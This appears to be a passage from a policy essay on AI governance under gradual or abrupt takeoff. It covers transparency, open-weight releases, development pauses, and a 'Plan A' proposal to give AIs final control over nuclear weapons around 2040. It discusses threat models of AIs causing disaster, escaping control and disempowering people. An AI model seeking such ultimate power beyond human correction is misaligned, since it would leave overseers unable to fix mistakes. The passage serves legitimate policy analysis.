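| AI Futures Project | mutual inspection and published research | about a decade, with a long pause | let many companies catch up | before and during the pause |

Reporting on automated research is useful whether AI takes off gradually or abruptly. In a gradual takeoff, it helps economists and regulators see what AI can do before output changes, and in an abrupt one it may be the only warning outsiders get. Incident reports, independent audits and whistleblower protection are useful in the same way, and governments can adopt any of these measures without first deciding who is right about growth.

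Stronger computer security and medical defences are also worth having either way. They reduce everyday crime and disease in a gradual takeoff, and they make it harder for people or AIs to cause a disaster in an abrupt one. Emergency plans have a similar advantage. Sarma and colleagues compare them with plans for a war over Taiwan, which defence officials prepare without agreeing how likely a war is. Sarma and colleagues add that tools made for the hardest scenarios often work in easier ones.

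Early release and secrecy are much harder to combine. If change is gradual, releasing systems early lets the public learn about them and keeps one company from gaining too much power. If change is abrupt, each release may help rivals build the next system before anyone can control it. The choice matters more for open-weight models, because a developer can't withdraw one after people have downloaded it.

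Publishing research raises the same problem. According to the subtitle of *Total research transparency would be nice*, a response to Plan A, the main benefit of transparency is that people could learn what is frightening and stop doing it. In the AI Futures Project's discussion on LessWrong, a critic replied that someone might publish an algorithm so efficient that dangerous AI would run on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centres useless. The critic wanted to restrict such knowledge to vetted researchers, as governments have done with military radar, and to let American and Chinese officials watch each other's laboratories.

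Kokotajlo answered that limits on what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that officials in both countries would also know the efficient algorithm, and could each run it in secret. Secrecy might keep dangerous knowledge from criminals but make the agreement between governments less stable. Companies could instead show sensitive results to several independent auditors and publish only their safety findings. The public would still get most of the warning, with less danger of someone copying the results, but would have to trust the auditors.

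Pauses in AI development can conflict with defence. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to protect people from other AIs. A pause helps if defenders can use existing models to repair important systems before attackers catch up, but does harm if attackers ignore it and defenders need better models to stop them.

Even people who expect enormous change disagree about using AI in government. Chan and colleagues want officials to adopt AI safely so that they can respond faster, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends removing obstacles to this. In an abrupt takeoff, a government without such help may respond too slowly to affect the outcome. But as AI replaces officials, the state needs the cooperation of fewer people, which is how gradual disempowerment begins. Plan A goes furthest by giving AIs final control over nuclear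 weapons and other ultimate powers of the state around 2040, once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, while leaving everyday policy to humans. This could prevent a coup or a nuclear war, but if the alignment researchers had made a mistake, people would have no force left to correct it.
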